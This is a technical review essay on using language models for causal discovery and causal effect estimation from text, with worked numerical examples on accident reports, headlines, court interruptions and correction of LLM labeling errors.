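Causal statements are harder to find when the writer doesn't use a word like "caused". *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on texts such as "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." The best model at detecting causal statements averaged 49.6%, and the best at extracting the cause and effect averaged 47.1%.

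The best detector scored only 34% when the cause and effect were in different sentences with no causal word between them. It did better on single sentences without a causal word (66%) than on single sentences with one (48%). This may be because the test included sentences such as "The cause of the rash is unknown", which contain a causal word but no causal statement. One small model averaged about 1%, far worse than guessing yes or no, so some of the low scores probably come from unusable answers. The annotators treated "Scientists believe X causes Y" as not causal, although a graph of claims is meant to record such statements.

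Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They collected 292 academic papers that each contain one main causal diagram, removed the diagram and explicit references to it, and had models reconstruct the diagram from the remaining text. The diagrams have an average of 25 concepts and 37 links.

| Model | Precision of links | Recall of links | Overall F1 |
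|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The large models were usually right about the links they drew, but they missed about 70% of the links in the diagrams. Some of the missed links may have been impossible to find, because about 12% of the diagrams' concepts don't appear in the text. On the other hand, the researchers told the models how many concepts to include, which someone working from accident reports wouldn't know. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

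Synthetic texts are much easier. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), a benchmark of invented passages with known graphs, the much older GPT-4 had an F1 above 85% on passages without distracting material. The two tests score answers differently, but a good result on synthetic text is weak evidence of good performance on real reports.

### Filling in the steps that writers leave out

People who write that climate change causes drought rarely explain how. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) had language models supply the missing steps for 276 cause-and-effect pairs from climate discussions on Reddit and X. One possible chain is climate change → different rainfall patterns → more dry periods → drought.

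A model can produce the whole graph at once, or it can list every plausible chain for a program to merge. A third approach builds chains step by step. The model suggests three possible next events, and a program extends the chains until they reach the effect or become too long. The search then favours branches that have reached the effect.

To check the links, two experts extracted 653 cause-and-effect pairs from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Allein and Moens then expanded the set to 1,560 pairs by counting A → C as valid whenever the reports support A → B and B → C. This rule can add false pairs. For example, heavy rain leads to flood warnings and flood warnings prevent drownings, but it doesn't follow that heavy rain prevents drownings overall.

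The largest run merged chains from nine models and produced 76,812 links. The database covered only 545 of them (0.7%), and 95% of those were valid. But a link counted as wrong only if the database contained a path in the opposite direction. A link between two unrelated events normally had no entry and was left out of the calculation. The 95% therefore shows that the models usually got the direction right for events that the IPCC connects, but it is almost no evidence about how many links they made up.

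The step-by-step search did worse. With a single model, about 83% of its checkable links for the pairs from X were valid. It may have done worse because it rewarded a chain for reaching the effect, whether or not the steps made sense. Allein and Moens say all their graphs represent beliefs, some of which may be false. A fact-checker can still use such a graph as a list of steps to verify.

### COAT

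To learn what causes serious injuries, one can treat the reports as data on what happened instead of collecting the investigators' opinions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World with Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called COAT. For the forklift reports it would work as follows:

1. Show a language model a few reports with serious injuries and a few without, and have it propose concepts that might explain the difference, with rules for coding them.
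2. Have a language model code every report for each concept. For late braking, the code might be 1 if the driver braked late, −1 if the driver braked in time, and 0 if the report doesn't mention it.
3. Run a causal discovery algorithm on the resulting table. Such an algorithm uses statistical patterns to work out which causal graphs could have produced the data.
4. Find a group of reports whose outcomes the concepts explain poorly, show the model examples from it, and repeat.

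The basic version stops when new concepts add no information about the outcome. It keeps the outcome's direct causes and direct effects, along with any other direct causes of those effects. The list for serious injury would therefore include the ambulance, and only the graph's arrows could show that the ambulance isn't a cause.

### Conditional independence

The algorithm in step 3 looks for *conditional independence*, which means that two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed. Suppose long shifts are linked to serious injuries only because they make drivers brake late. Shift length and serious injuries are then unrelated among drivers who brake equally late.

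| | After a long shift | After a normal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Driver braked late | 60% | 20% |
| Serious injury, if the driver braked late | 50% | 50% |
| Serious injury, if not | 10% | 10% |
| Serious injury, all accidents | 34% | 18% |

Long shifts and serious injuries are clearly related (34% against 18%), but shift length makes no difference to injuries among drivers who braked late or among those who braked in time. The algorithm therefore removes the direct link between shifts and injuries. It keeps the links between shifts and late braking and between late braking and injuries.

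It still doesn't know which way the arrows point. Write L for a long shift, B for late braking and I for a serious injury. The probability of any combination of the three can be written as

P(L) × P(B | L) × P(I | B) = P(B) × P(L | B) × P(I | B) = P(I) × P(B | I) × P(L | B)

The first expression corresponds to the graph L → B → I, the second to L ← B → I, and the third to L ← B ← I. Because the three expressions are equal, the graphs fit the data equally well, and more reports wouldn't help us choose between them. We can choose the first graph because we know that the shift came before the braking and the braking before the injury.

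In the graph L → B ← I, by contrast, shifts and injuries both cause late braking. If they had no other connection, they would be unrelated overall but related among drivers who braked late. We can use this pattern to find the direction of some arrows. Suppose the reports also mention worn brakes, which are unrelated to shift length overall but related to it among drivers who braked late. The arrows from shifts and worn brakes must then point towards late braking. If an arrow also ran from injury to late braking, shifts and injuries would be related among these drivers. They aren't, so the arrow runs from late braking to injury.

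COAT uses an algorithm called FCI, which allows for unmeasured confounders. Where the tests can't determine what belongs at one end of a link, FCI draws a small circle there instead of an arrowhead or a plain end. The extended version of COAT tries to resolve these circles by looking for further concepts next to them, like worn brakes in the example. All of this assumes that no real effects cancel out exactly, since that would hide a link.

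### How well COAT works

Liu and colleagues tested COAT on 200 apple reviews that GPT-4 wrote from a known causal graph. With GPT-4o proposing the concepts, COAT recovered the links with an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.62 when GPT-4o classified the causal relation between each pair of concepts directly. GPT-4o's direct classifications included all the true links, but more than half of the links in its output were false.

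In a second test, the task was to determine which of two linked variables caused the other, or whether a hidden confounder explained the link. In one version, an apple's market potential influenced its rating, although models tend to predict the opposite. GPT-4.1-mini got none of these cases right when it reasoned from sample reviews, while COAT with the same model got 60% right. This is a good reason to use statistics to check a model's predictions about causes.

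Other researchers got much worse results with COAT. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DKCD*, tested it on synthetic notes about patients with diabetes or respiratory disease. The notes only implied several important conditions. With GPT-4o, COAT found 31% of the diabetes concepts and 25% of the respiratory ones, and its F1 for links was 0.28 and 0.15. Their own method, which looks up medical knowledge before proposing and coding concepts, scored 0.40 and 0.68. The comparison may favour their method somewhat, because they also used medical knowledge databases to create the test data.

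A missing concept can also create a false link in the graph. If the model never proposes late braking, shifts and injuries stay related whatever else the algorithm holds fixed, so the algorithm draws a direct link between them. Coding errors have a similar effect. Suppose the model overlooks late braking in a random 20% of the reports that mention it. Among the reports it codes as having no late braking, 19% of the accidents after long shifts involve serious injuries, compared with 12% after normal shifts. With enough reports, the algorithm will detect this difference and draw a link that doesn't exist. Random errors are enough to cause this in the example, although Liu and colleagues expected little interference from the coding errors in their reviews, which they found were unrelated to the coded concepts.

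Real reports cause two further problems. First, writers choose what to mention, and COAT codes any concept they leave out as 0. After a serious injury, an investigator may check the driver's hours more carefully, so the injury partly determines whether the report mentions a long shift. Second, the reports cover only accidents, which can make separate causes of accidents, such as tired drivers and wet floors, look related, like the fuel spills and deaths in the reports of closed roads. An algorithm that ignores how the reports came about could infer a causal link from this.

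Researchers can add outside knowledge to help answer causal questions that the data leave open. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, compared the graphs produced by several methods with two graphs that experts had drawn for studies of how children with cerebral palsy walk. A standard discovery algorithm that used only patient data had F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.24. The best language model setups scored 0.83 and 0.71.

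Access to research papers helped with one graph but not with the other, where a model without access did best. The language models agreed with the experts far more often than the algorithm did, but the experts' graphs are partly based on the medical literature, so a mistaken belief common in that literature could appear in both the experts' graphs and the models' answers.

### A graph of the model's own reasoning

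COAT uses a language model to study the world. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses similar steps to study the language model itself. The nodes in its graph are concepts rather than the parts of the network that make up a circuit.

Their first dataset is LIBERTy's forum posts about migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In a graph of the model's reasoning, the arrows have to run the opposite way from those in LIBERTy's own graph, from the symptoms to the predicted disease. The method has four stages:

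1. *Predictions.* The model diagnoses each post. Its answers replace the true labels because they are what the graph has to explain.
2. *Concepts.* The model reads small batches of posts with different diagnoses and proposes concepts that distinguish them. It then codes each post by which diagnoses each concept supports. A headache might support both migraine and sinusitis, for example. With three diseases there are eight possible codes, from "none" to "all three". The method drops concepts that rarely favour some diseases over others.
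3. *Rewriting.* The model changes one concept at a time, producing a chain of new posts from each original.
4. *Graph search.* A causal discovery algorithm called σ-CG looks for a graph that fits the codes and predictions from the expanded set of posts. Unlike many such algorithms, it allows loops, in case two concepts influence each other.

The third stage is needed because real posts contain only some combinations of symptoms. For each concept, the program picks a disease at random. If the concept supports that disease, the model has to rewrite the post to remove that support; otherwise, it has to add support. In the researchers' example, the post "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes a sign of migraine.

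The program accepts a rewrite if, according to the model's new codes, the chosen concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two other concepts (depending on the setting) have changed with it. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each chain runs for 11 rounds.

The second condition keeps the rewrites focused, but it can remove evidence. If the model's reading of one symptom affects its reading of three others, a rewrite that shows this will fail the condition. The method also assumes that the text influences the prediction only through the concepts, so a formatting quirk that changed the diagnosis could never appear in the graph.

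### Testing the model's graph

Nobody knows the true graph of a model's reasoning, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested their graphs indirectly. They used a simple regression to predict the model's answer from only the concepts with arrows pointing directly to the prediction, called its *parents*. They compared the accuracy with the average for all sets of concepts missing at least one parent. The tasks were diagnosis, judging whether film reviews were positive, and choosing the better of two answers to a question.

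| Model | Diagnosis, parents | Diagnosis, other sets | Reviews, parents | Reviews, other sets | Answers, parents | Answers, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Guessing would score 0.33 on diagnosis and 0.50 on the other tasks. The parents did better than the average alternative in every case, but this is an easy comparison. If two of four concepts are parents, for example, the average covers the 12 of 16 possible sets that lack at least one parent. The two most predictive concepts, chosen without drawing a graph, would probably beat that average too.

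A stricter test is whether the parents were among the three best sets. On diagnosis, they always were for Gemini-2-Flash and GPT-OSS, and they were half the time for Qwen3. This is fairly good evidence that the parents are informative, but it doesn't show that they are causes, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of concepts.

Good prediction also can't establish which way an arrow points. The researchers fixed the direction in advance for the model's final answer by allowing arrows only into it. For links between concepts, they repeated the regression test, predicting each concept from its parents. The parents usually predicted well, but a concept's effects can predict it just as well as its causes can.

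The most serious problem is that the same model proposes the concepts, codes the posts, rewrites them and judges the rewrites. A code records the model's judgment of which diseases a symptom supports. The model could diagnose migraine first and then code the headache as a sign of migraine, much as it might write a rationale to justify an answer it had already reached. The code would predict the diagnosis well, but the graph's arrow from the code to the diagnosis would point the wrong way. An accuracy of 0.67 is not very high given how much the codes contain about the diagnosis. Either the concepts leave out much of what the model uses, or the regression is too simple to capture how the model combines them.

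Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's judgements of its own texts may be wrong, and suggest having people or other models check them. They also report that the graphs stopped changing as the chains grew longer, so more rewriting of the same kind makes no difference. But they searched for concepts only once, and starting again with a new search might give a different graph. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the differences between the three models' graphs reflect different reasoning or chance.

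The rewritten posts would allow a more direct test of the graph. If it has an arrow from light sensitivity to the diagnosis, changing light sensitivity while the other concepts stay fixed should change the diagnosis in at least some posts. If it shows that a symptom acts only through another concept, changing the symptom while that concept stays fixed should have no effect on the diagnosis. People or a different model would have to check that the rewrites changed only the intended concepts.

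## Estimating the effect of a feature of a text

A causal graph shows which factors affect which others, but an editor deciding whether to put surprise words in headlines also wants to know how many extra clicks they would bring. The supposed cause here is a feature of the text itself, and its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other features of the text that tend to occur with it.

### Surprise words and question marks

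Suppose a website shows each visitor a randomly chosen headline. 1.0% of visitors click a plain headline, surprise words add 0.1 percentage points, and a question mark adds 0.5. (These numbers are invented. In the Upworthy tests, headlines that asked a question tended to get fewer clicks.) The site's writers often combine the two features, so 80% of headlines with surprise words have a question mark, compared with 20% of the others.

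| | Click rate with question mark | Click rate without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise words | 1.6% (80% of these headlines) | 1.1% (20%) | 1.5% |
| No surprise words | 1.5% (20%) | 1.0% (80%) | 1.1% |

The averages differ by 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 points, four times the effect of surprise words. Comparing headlines within each column gives the correct effect, 0.1 points. Showing headlines to visitors at random, as in the Upworthy tests, doesn't separate the two features.

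### What has to hold

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, set out three conditions for estimating an effect from such comparisons:

- *No unmeasured confounders.* Once we hold the recorded confounders fixed, texts with and without the feature must not differ in anything else that affects the outcome.
- *Overlap.* Every kind of text must occur both with and without the feature. If all headlines with surprise words had question marks and no others did, the raw difference would be 0.6 points, and no analysis could divide it between the two.
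- *Consistency.* The feature must be one well-defined thing, and the outcome for one text must not depend on the features of other texts. If "surprise words" covers both "unexpected" and "you won't believe", which may have different effects, the estimate describes an unknown mixture.

With T for the feature, X for the confounders and Y for the outcome, the average effect is then

E_X [ E(Y | T = 1, X) − E(Y | T = 0, X) ]

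which is the within-column comparison, averaged over the columns. The researcher also has to measure T, X and Y correctly, and some or all of them may have to come from text. Which condition is hardest to meet depends on the role the text plays.

When the text is the cause, the main threat to the estimate is other features of the same text. Feder and colleagues ask whether addressing readers as "you" makes a forum post more likely to be reported as offensive. Posts that do this may also be less polite, so the researcher has to measure politeness too, and there must be polite and impolite posts both with and without this form of address. Writers and readers may also disagree about whether a text has the feature. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, study whether polite complaints get faster responses. We can tell a writer to be polite, but the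 response depends on whether the reader finds the complaint polite. The effects of intended and perceived politeness are equal if readers perceive what writers intend.

When the text is the *outcome*, an experiment can satisfy the first two conditions. A forum could randomly assign abusive users to a suspension of a day or a week and see which makes their later posts less toxic. The main difficulty is then measuring toxicity.

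When the text contains a *confounder*, the researcher has to control for enough of the text, but not too much. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a female icon attracts harassment on a forum. Users with that icon may write more about certain topics, and some topics attract more harassment, so the researcher has to compare posts on the same topic. If the measure of topic is crude, some confounding remains. But a very detailed representation of the post may also include phrases that reveal the author's gender. The representation then almost determines the icon, which leaves few similar posts with different icons to compare.

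A text can also be a *mediator*, as when a lawyer's gender affects how they speak and their speech affects how judges treat them. All three conditions then apply to both steps, along with some further conditions discussed below.

### Discovering on one half, estimating on the other

Any such study needs a rule that turns a text into a measurement, such as a list of keywords, instructions for human coders or a trained model. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls this rule the *codebook function*, g. Researchers rarely know in advance which g they want, so they develop it by looking at the data. If they then use the same texts to estimate the effect, two things can go wrong.

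One problem is overfitting. A researcher who keeps revising the codebook is likely to end up with a version that shows a difference between the groups by chance.

The other problem occurs even in a perfect experiment. Suppose the forum uses an algorithm to sort the suspended users' later posts into two clusters, which the researchers label toxic and non-toxic. If Ann had been suspended for a week instead of a day, she might have written something different. That could have shifted the boundary between the clusters and moved Bob's post from one to the other, even though Bob's suspension and post were the same. Bob's measured outcome therefore depends on Ann's treatment, which violates consistency. Without further assumptions, nobody can work out whether the estimate is biased or how much it varies.

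Egami and colleagues' solution is to split the texts at random into two parts. Researchers can examine the first part as often as they like while they develop g. They then fix g, apply it to the second part and estimate the effect there. Bob's outcome now depends only on his own post, and a chance pattern from the first part is unlikely to recur in the second. However, each stage has fewer texts, and splitting does not address confounding.

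Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, build on this for randomised trials with text outcomes:

1. Train a classifier to guess from a text whether its author was in the treatment group, and test it on held-out texts. If it beats chance there, the treatment affected the texts in some way.
2. Have a language model propose themes that distinguish the groups, using only the training texts.
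3. Have a person score the held-out texts for these themes without knowing which group they came from.
4. Compare how well the themes alone predict the group with how well the unrestricted classifier does. If the themes do much worse, they leave out part of the difference.

Their demonstration compares two groups of academic abstracts, not the two arms of a trial, so it shows that the procedure can describe differences between texts but isn't evidence of any effect.

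### The isolated effect

In the headline example, 0.4 and 0.1 are both answers to sensible questions. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the *natural effect* of a feature, which includes the effects of whatever normally accompanies it. The natural effect suits features that are hard to imagine alone, such as optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. But an editor who adds surprise words to existing headlines and changes nothing else will gain 0.1 points rather than the natural effect of 0.4.

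Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call this second quantity the *isolated causal effect*. Write a for the feature (1 if present, 0 if not) and r for the rest of the text. The isolated effect is

τ = E[ Y(1, r) − Y(0, r) ], with r drawn from the same distribution P* in both cases

The choice of P* matters if the effect depends on the rest of the text. Suppose half of all headlines have surprise words and half are questions, including 80% of those with surprise words. Suppose also that surprise words add 0.2 points to questions and nothing to other headlines. Their isolated effect is then 0.1 averaged over all headlines, but 0.16 averaged over the headlines that already have surprise words.

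To estimate τ over all texts, Lin and colleagues combine a model g(a, r) that predicts the outcome with a weight w for each text:

estimate = average of [g(1, r) − g(0, r)] + average of w × [Y − g(a, r)]

The weight is 1/P(a = 1 | r) for texts with the feature and −1/P(a = 0 | r) for texts without it. The second average corrects the first for the model's errors and gives rare combinations more weight. The estimate is right on average if either g or the weights are right.

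In practice, r has to be a simplified representation of the text, such as an embedding or a list of word categories, and leaving something out of it can bias the estimate. The bias is at most

σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

where σ is the typical (root mean square) error of g, and ν is the typical size of the weights. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in outcomes the omitted information explains, and C_D how much it would change the weights.

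If r leaves out question marks in the headline example and we ignore chance variation in clicks, the model predicts 1.5% with surprise words and 1.1% without, and its typical error is 0.2 points. Every weight is 2 or −2, so ν = 2. Question marks explain all the remaining variation, so C_Y = 1. Including them would raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25. C_D is the square root of the proportional increase, √(2.25/4) = 0.75. The bound is therefore 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.3 points, which equals the difference between the estimated effect without question marks (0.4 points) and with them (0.1 points).

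With real texts, nobody knows C_Y and C_D. Lin and colleagues therefore report a *robustness value*, the size of the estimate divided by σν. This is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be before the true effect could have the opposite sign. Here it is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, and the actual product is only 0.75, so the estimate must have the correct sign, even though it is four times the true effect.

A more detailed r usually makes σ smaller but ν larger. In the example, ν is 2.5 when r includes question marks. If 98% of headlines with surprise words and 2% of the others had question marks, ν would be 7.1, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few unusual headlines.

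### Using the internals of the model that wrote the text

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, get their representation of the text from the language model that wrote it. Their main example is whether a military background makes voters rate a political candidate more highly:

1. An open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, writes candidate biographies, some of them with a military background. It can also copy existing biographies word for word. It always picks the most probable token.
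2. Randomly chosen respondents read the biographies and rate the candidates.
3. The researchers save the model's hidden state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A small network compresses this list into a shorter summary, the *deconfounder*, and predicts ratings from it, with separate outputs for biographies with and without a military background.
5. A second model estimates from the summary how likely each biography is to include a military background. The researchers combine both models in a weighted estimate like Lin and colleagues'.

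Asking the model for a military biography doesn't remove the confounding by itself, because the model has learned what else such biographies usually contain. The researchers also can't hold the full internal representation fixed, because it determines the text, including whether the text mentions military service, so there is no overlap. The summary is less likely to encode military service, since the network already has separate outputs for the two kinds of biography. It may still do so, and Imai and Nakamura recommend checking whether the estimated probabilities from step 5 are close to 0 or 1.

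The method also requires *separability*, meaning that the feature could change while everything else that affects the outcome stays the same. A combat medal would be hard to separate from military service, because it can't appear in the biography of someone who never served.

In simulations based on an earlier experiment, the method had less bias than methods that learn the confounders from BERT embeddings. Imai and Nakamura then applied it to the data from that experiment, in which 1,886 voters rated biographies from a set of 1,246 on a scale from 0 to 100. Military experience had a significant effect on the ratings. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) extends the approach to texts and images that act as confounders.

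### Turning up a feature inside the model

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) change the feature inside the language model instead of asking for it in the prompt. They use sparse autoencoder features that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil comments at Californian council meetings. They turn one feature up by varying amounts while the model writes a reply, and measure how strongly the feature appears in the reply.

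In one example, Qwen2.5-7B replied to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers, with a feature for insults increased by different amounts. With no increase, the reply politely supported the ban. With a medium increase, it politely opposed the ban, although the measured level of insult had barely risen. With a large increase, it mocked the resident. A reader who disliked the last reply could have been reacting to the insults or to the change of position.

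Adjusting for the text's embedding runs into the overlap problem again, because the embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was strong or weak. Feldman and colleagues therefore *residualise* the embedding. They predict each number in the embedding from the strength of the feature, subtract the prediction and keep the remainder.

They tested this on 607,500 generated texts, based on 300 originals from each of three datasets. They compared the 20% of texts in which a feature was strongest with the 20% in which it was weakest, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Adjusting for the residualised embeddings gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embeddings.

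However, residualising can also remove the information needed to deal with confounding. In the headline example, we would predict question marks from surprise words (80% or 20%) and keep only the difference from that prediction, q. The click rate is then

1.1 + 0.4 × (surprise words) + 0.5 × q

so a regression on surprise words and q brings back the misleading 0.4. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the part they had removed had no influence. Their theoretical bound does allow for it. The bias can be as large as 2Lδ, where δ is how much the rest of the text still differs between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly outcomes respond to such differences.

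### Searching for the most influential feature

The methods described so far estimate the effect of a feature that someone has chosen. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search for the feature with the largest effect. In their example, an instructor wants to know how to describe a course so that more students enrol. She can't change the subject, so the search covers only style.

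The method first predicts enrolment from the course's content and circumstances, such as its level and meeting time. It then looks for a score f, between 0 and 1, that is high for descriptions whose courses do better than predicted and low for those that do worse. In symbols, it maximises

E[ f(A, X) × (Y − m(R, X)) ]

where A is the description, R its content, X the circumstances, Y the enrolment and m the prediction. Finally, people compare high-scoring and low-scoring descriptions to work out what the feature is.

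Wibisono and Wang tested the method on Yahoo Answers comments with simulated outcomes that depended on how formal the comment was. The learned feature had a contrast of 1.4 on held-out comments, compared with 2.0 for a perfect split by formality and 0.24 for the best split by topic. In another version, formal comments did better in threads where people wanted advice, and informal ones did better in casual threads. The method also detected this reversal: formal comments scored 0.85 on average in advice threads and 0.22 in casual ones.

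These results show that the method can recover a feature that someone has built into the outcomes. With real outcomes, it needs a record of everything that influences both the description and enrolment. Formality must also vary independently of other style features, such as brevity, among descriptions with the same content and circumstances. Otherwise the estimate applies to several features together. For the headlines, the search would probably give high scores to the combination of surprise words and question marks. Wibisono and Wang recommend the method mainly for exploration.

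### When the text is in the middle

*Text as Causal Mediators* (2021) proposes a design for studying whether people from different social groups are treated differently because of how they speak. Its example is the US Supreme Court, where an advocate's gender may affect how often the justices interrupt. This effect could come partly from the advocate's language, such as hesitations, and partly from the justices responding directly to gender.

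Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of men's statements and 60% of women's contain a hesitation. The justices interrupt 20% of men's statements that contain a hesitation and 10% of those that don't. For women, the figures are 30% and 15%. The middle rows of the table combine the justices' response to one gender with the other gender's speech.

| Justices respond as they do to | Hesitations as common as for | Statements interrupted |
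|---|---|---|
| men | men | 14% |
| men | women | 16% |
| women | men | 21% |
| women | women | 24% |

The total effect of being a woman is 24 − 14 = 10 points. The indirect effect is the change from switching only the mediator, here speech, as in activation patching. That change is 16 − 14 = 2 points. *Difference-in-differences with a mediator* (2026) measures the direct effect with the mediator already switched, which gives 24 − 16 = 8 points, so the two add up to the total. Measuring the indirect effect with the justices' response to women instead gives 24 − 21 = 3 points and leaves 7 for the direct effect.

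Researchers can rerun a model with one part swapped, but they can't rerun a court hearing with one advocate's gender and another's speech. To estimate these effects from transcripts, they must assume *sequential ignorability*, which means that nothing unmeasured influences both the advocate's gender and the interruptions, or both the speech and the interruptions. The second condition is harder to satisfy because, for example, a weak case could make an advocate hesitate and also provoke interruptions. Recording the strength of the case isn't enough if women get weaker cases because of their gender, since holding strength fixed would remove part of gender's effect.

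*Text as Causal Mediator*, a poster on the same design, adds that researchers can estimate a separate indirect effect for each aspect of language only if the aspects are independent of each other. The aspects would not be independent if, for example, hesitations led advocates to use more hedging words.

Some studies check only whether the cause changes the mediator. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) defines this effect separately from the indirect effect, and finding it isn't enough to show an indirect effect. For example, gender might affect hesitation only among new advocates, while the justices react to hesitation only in experienced ones. Gender would then affect hesitation, and hesitation would affect interruptions, but none of gender's effect on interruptions would go through hesitation.

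### Correcting a language model's labels

Researchers increasingly have a language model label the texts, and even rare labeling errors can bias an estimate. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show that the bias depends on whether the errors are related to the other variables in the analysis.

Suppose Democrats and Republicans in Congress each sponsor half of all bills, and 12% of the Democratic bills and 10% of the Republican bills are about health. A language model labels every bill correctly except for 6% of the Democratic ones, which it wrongly labels as health bills. Its labels are 97% accurate, but the gap between the parties calculated from them is 8 percentage points, when the true gap is 2.

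The correction takes three steps:

1. Estimate the gap using the model's labels for all the bills.
2. Have people label a small random sample, and estimate how much the model's error differs between the parties. Here the answer is about 6 points.
3. Subtract the second number from the first: 8 − 6 = 2.

The estimate in step 2 is uncertain. If people label 250 bills and the model labels another 4,750, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Using only the 250 hand-labelled bills would give a standard error of about 4.0 points, so the model's labels still make the estimate more precise.

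Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on real bills that trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt, topic and sponsor characteristic. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, but the corrected ones had almost no bias and always had a lower average squared error than estimates from the hand-labelled bills alone. Results were similar with 125 hand-labelled bills.

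Without such a sample, the result can depend on the choice of model and prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to stock returns. The estimates varied in size and direction, so a researcher could keep changing the prompt until they got the result they wanted.

The simple subtraction works when the label is the outcome of the regression. Pryzant and colleagues show that when the label is the supposed cause, as with surprise words, errors in it shrink the estimate if the researcher has adjusted for the rest of the text, the labels are better than chance, and the effect has the same direction in all texts. If 10% of the complaints labelled polite aren't polite, and 20% of those labelled impolite are polite, the estimate will be 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 70% of the true effect. Without the adjustment,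 the bias can be of any size and in either direction. In their simulations with Amazon reviews, estimates could become unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.
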